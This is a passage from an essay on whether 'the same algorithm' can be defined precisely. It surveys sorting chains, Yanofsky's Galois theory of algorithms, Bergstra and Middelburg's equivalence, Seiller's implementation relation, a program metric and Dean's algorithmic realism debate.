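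One person may also give different answers depending on the purpose. Suppose program G turns one text into another, and program F then reads the result. We could run G, store all its output, and run F on it. Or we could start F at once and, whenever it needs a character, run G again from the beginning to find that character and forget the rest. The first method needs memory for the whole text, while the second needs very little memory but runs G about a million times for a text of a million characters. A programmer with strict limits on time or memory has to treat these as different algorithms, while a programmer without such limits may call the difference an implementation detail. A mathematician who wants to extend Euclid's method to polynomials may care only about whether each remainder is smaller than the divisor in some suitable sense.

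### A pile of exam papers

Even one person's judgments, made for one purpose, about which algorithms are the same may not be transitive, and so may not form an equivalence relation. Blass and colleagues illustrate this with the way one of them puts exam papers in alphabetical order. He divides the pile into small stacks and sorts each by *insertion*, taking the papers one at a time and putting each in its place among those already sorted. Then he merges the stacks in pairs until one is left. He uses stacks of three to five papers only because that is convenient.

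With 64 papers, his rule gives stacks of four. The table shows the maximum number of comparisons for each stack size.

| Papers in each stack | Comparisons in inserting | Comparisons in merging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 321 | 321 |
| 2 | 32 | 289 | 321 |
| 4 | 96 | 241 | 337 |
| 8 | 224 | 185 | 409 |
| 16 | 480 | 125 | 605 |
| 32 | 992 | 63 | 1,055 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 0 | 2,016 |

One way to sort papers is to divide them into stacks of a fixed size, sort each stack by insertion sort, and then merge the stacks. With one paper per stack, this is mergesort, since a stack of one paper needs no sorting. With all the papers in one stack, it is insertion sort, since there is nothing to merge. Many people would say that changing the stack size does not change the algorithm. But if each stack size gives the same algorithm as the next, then by transitivity mergesort is the same algorithm as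 insertion sort, which nobody believes.

The total nearly doubles with each of the last few rows, so someone might object that those rows are not so similar. We can make the steps smaller by setting aside j of the 64 papers, sorting them by insertion, sorting the rest by mergesort, and merging the two piles. This is mergesort when j is 0 and insertion sort when j is 64. Raising j by 1 moves a single paper from one pile to the other.

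Blass and colleagues build a similar chain from a tree of 63 yes-or-no questions, in which each answer determines the next question and six answers lead to a result. One program asks only those six. Another asks all 63 at the start and looks up the result in an enormous table. The programs between them ask the first k questions at the start and the rest as needed, and increasing k by 1 looks like a change in bookkeeping.

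### Vague like "heap"

The chains have the same form as the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet removing grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. "Heap" is vague but has clear cases, and so does "the same algorithm". A program and a copy of it with renamed variables clearly express the same algorithm, while mergesort and insertion sort are clearly different algorithms.

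Vagueness also doesn't prevent us from drawing a line. If we draw one anywhere in the table and count the rows above it as one algorithm and the rows below it as another, we get an equivalence relation, which is transitive. The relation "too similar to be worth distinguishing" is not transitive, for algorithms or for heights and colours. The chains therefore show that people's judgments don't settle where the line goes, but they don't show that sameness of algorithms cannot be an equivalence relation.

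The sorting chain also depends on a fixed number of papers, whereas a sorting algorithm normally has to work for any number. For n papers, the method needs on the order of n log n comparisons if the stack size is fixed, however large, and on the order of n² if the number of stacks is fixed. Blass and colleagues note that one can keep increasing the stack size without ever reaching insertion sort, and keep increasing the number of stacks without ever reaching mergesort. No finite number of such steps leads from one algorithm to the other, although methods that adjust the stack size to n lie in between.

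The disagreement about Euclid's method is more serious for Shore's project. People agree on how many steps the division and subtraction methods take, so they are not disputing where to draw a line, but whether "the same" should mean the same steps or the same idea. Likewise, two copies of a novel are the same book to a reader but two books to a librarian allocating shelf space. We can't say whether they are the same until someone specifies in what respect. I think this rules out a single relation that serves all purposes. An exact relation for a particular purpose may still be possible, and several people have tried to supply one.

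### Relations to choose from

Yanofsky (2018), in *Galois Theory of Algorithms*, accepts that the choice of which programs count as the same algorithm is subjective, and studies all the possible choices together. He allows any division of programs into classes, as long as the programs in each class compute the same function, and calls the result an "algorithmic universe". He describes each universe by the ways of rearranging programs within their classes. Suppose p, q and r compute the same function. If p and q form one class and r another, there are two rearrangements, because one can either swap p and q or leave everything in place. If all three form one class, there are six. Yanofsky proves that the universes correspond exactly to certain groups of rearrangements, much as the French mathematician Évariste Galois matched systems of numbers with groups of symmetries.

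The theorem gives no reason to prefer one universe, because the same correspondence holds whenever a collection is divided into classes. Yanofsky's comparison of particular universes is more informative. If programs count as the same when they differ only in how their steps are grouped, we can test for sameness by rewriting both programs in a standard form. This test also works for the rules about doing two things to one input. Once the rules for repetition are included, it seems that no program can always tell whether two programs are the same.

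Bergstra and Middelburg (2014), in *On Algorithmic Equivalence of Instruction Sequences for Computing Bit String Functions*, hold that programs can express the same algorithm to different degrees, and look for a relation that is good enough in a very simple case. Their programs turn a fixed number of input bits into a fixed number of output bits. The only instructions are to set or read a one-bit register, to jump forward, and to stop. Two programs are equivalent if some series of these changes leads from one to the other:

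- replacing a program with one that behaves identically when it runs
- exchanging 0 and 1 throughout in a spare register
- renumbering the spare registers
- reversing two successive instructions whose order never matters.

They prove that equivalent programs compute the same function in the same number of steps. The converse is false, but their example does not show this. Its two programs differ only in whether they finish by setting a spare register to 0 or to 1, and exchanging 0 and 1 in that register turns one program into the other. A valid counterexample is a program that finishes by setting a spare register, paired with one that finishes by reading it. These take the same number of steps, but none of the four changes turns setting into reading.

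This relation distinguishes algorithms much more finely than ordinary usage does. Equivalent programs take the same number of steps, so removing one useless step gives a different algorithm, and Euclid's two methods are also different algorithms.

Bergstra and Middelburg reply to Blass and colleagues that people are bound to disagree about whether two algorithms are the same as long as nobody has defined sameness, so this disagreement is weak evidence that no definition is possible. The reply is fair where a definition could end the dispute, as one did for "polyhedron". But a definition of sameness that suits one purpose would give the wrong answer for another.

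### A one-way relation

Seiller holds that one program can implement several algorithms, so he does not define algorithms by an equivalence relation between programs. Any program that implements Euclid's subtraction method also implements the division method, but a program that finds remainders by long division does not implement the subtraction method. The programs for the subtraction method are therefore only some of the programs for the division method, whereas two equivalence classes are either identical or have no members in common. Seiller proves more generally that if filling in the details of some operations in algorithm A gives algorithm B, every program that implements B also implements A.

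Blass and colleagues had noticed something similar. They imagine someone who works through a detailed program B, understands it, and exclaims that B is "just the same as" some more abstract A. Nobody would say that A is just the same as B. They set this aside because the speaker would admit, if questioned, that B only implements A. For Seiller, implementation is the important relation, and it explains why both sides in the dispute over Euclid have a point, since the two methods are different but one is a more detailed form of the other.

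It helps less with the exam papers. A program may carry out the sorting step in Seiller's mergesort graph by any method, so every row of the table except the last implements mergesort, including the one that sorts two stacks of 32 by insertion. The boundary is exact, but few people would have put it there.

### A distance between programs

Seiller suggests defining a distance between algorithms. Doubrovinski (2026), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, defines one between programs, hoping it will distinguish trivial rewriting from real differences of method.

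A permitted transformation is a procedure that takes the text of any program and always returns the text of a program that computes the same function. Adding a comment and renaming a variable are examples. The complexity of a transformation is roughly the length of the shortest description from which a machine could reconstruct it. We may apply many transformations in turn to get from one program to another. The distance between the two programs is the complexity of the most complex transformation in the sequence, where we choose the sequence that makes this as small as possible.

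A permitted transformation must preserve the function of every program it is applied to. This rules out turning one program into any other for the same function by copying the second into the first as a comment, one character at a time, and then flipping a switch that makes the comment the active program. Flipping the switch would change the function of a program whose comment computes something else, and no procedure can always tell whether two programs compute the same function.

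Doubrovinski proves several results about this distance:

- For every function, there are programs that lie as far apart as one likes. Only finitely many transformations cost less than a given amount. If they were enough to reach every program for the function from a single starting program, we could list all these programs by applying the transformations over and over. No such list is possible.
- The distance from A to C is never greater than the larger of the distances from A to B and from B to C. A long chain of cheap steps therefore never leads far. The distance from B to A may differ from the distance from A to B, but only by a fixed amount.
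- Replacing one part of a program with another program for the same function moves the whole program no further than the distance between the two parts, plus a constant that does not depend on the rest.
- For any function with values for infinitely many inputs, no procedure can estimate the distances even roughly, even with an oracle for the halting problem.

The second result would remove the conflict with transitivity. If we count programs as the same algorithm when they lie within a chosen distance of each other, they fall into separate classes, up to the fixed amount.

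The distance doesn't separate the algorithms that people want to tell apart. We can add a comment to a mergesort program containing the text of an insertion sort program and a formal proof that the two compute the same function. One fixed transformation can check any such proof and switch to the other program if the proof is correct. It never changes a program's function, because it does nothing when the proof is missing or wrong. So all pairs of programs that are provably equivalent in a standard axiom system lie within one fixed distance of each other, and Doubrovinski's results hold only up to fixed constants. His distance measures how hard it is to certify that two programs agree, not how much their methods differ. He also leaves open whether it is the only distance with the properties he wants.

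### Whether there is an object to define

The philosopher Walter Dean questions whether algorithms are mathematical objects. The view that they are is called "algorithmic realism", following Dean (2016), *Algorithms and the mathematical foundations of computer science*. One argument for this view, given in Dean (2013), *Algorithms and Ontology*, is that we need to prove algorithms correct and analyse their running times, as if they were mathematical objects. *Formal Characterisations of Algorithm* (Thompson, 2020) lists everyday claims that also suggest it, such as that mergesort and quicksort are different sorting algorithms.

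The difficulty is finding objects that algorithms could be. Identifying an algorithm directly with a machine or a system of equations runs into Moschovakis's problem that many machines have an equal claim to be mergesort. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised the same problem about numbers in his 1965 essay *What Numbers Could Not Be*. He concluded that 2 is not a set, because none of the sets that could represent it has a better claim than the others. Dean echoed the title in his doctoral thesis, *What Algorithms Could Not Be*.

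One could instead define an algorithm as a class of equivalent programs, just as mathematicians define a rational number as a class of equivalent fractions. But according to Bergstra and Middelburg, Dean agrees with Blass and colleagues that no equivalence relation captures when two programs express the same algorithm. If neither approach works, "mergesort" may not name a mathematical object.

Most results about algorithms can be stated without treating algorithms as objects. "Mergesort needs at most n log₂ n comparisons" can mean that every program that follows certain instructions stays within that limit. "No algorithm decides which formulas are valid" follows from a theorem about machines together with the Church–Turing thesis. Treating algorithms as objects is harder to avoid when people count them, or say that two people independently discovered the same one.

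Agreement among independent definitions would be a strong answer to Dean, as it was for computable functions in the 1930s. So far the definitions disagree even about Euclid's two methods. These are different algorithms if every step must match, as Gurevich's theorem requires, but Seiller treats one as a more detailed form of the other.

Another answer is that an algorithm is an object only relative to a purpose or a level of detail. Similarly, geometers call two triangles congruent if they match exactly and similar if they match apart from size, and each relation gives a legitimate notion of shape. Thompson (2023), in *Algorithms and execution traces*, bases an account on the traces that a procedure leaves when someone carries it out, applies it to the identity of algorithms and their dependence on level of detail, and reconstructs computability theory within it.

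One can also reply that Dean asks for too much. Blass and colleagues observe that nobody has a satisfactory criterion for when two formal deductions represent the same proof, and Doubrovinski notes that Hilbert considered including this question in his 1900 list of problems. Mathematicians haven't concluded that there are no proofs. But in this comparison a program corresponds to a formal deduction, and everyone accepts that programs are mathematical objects. An algorithm corresponds to the proof that several deductions share, and it is just as unclear whether that proof is a mathematical object.
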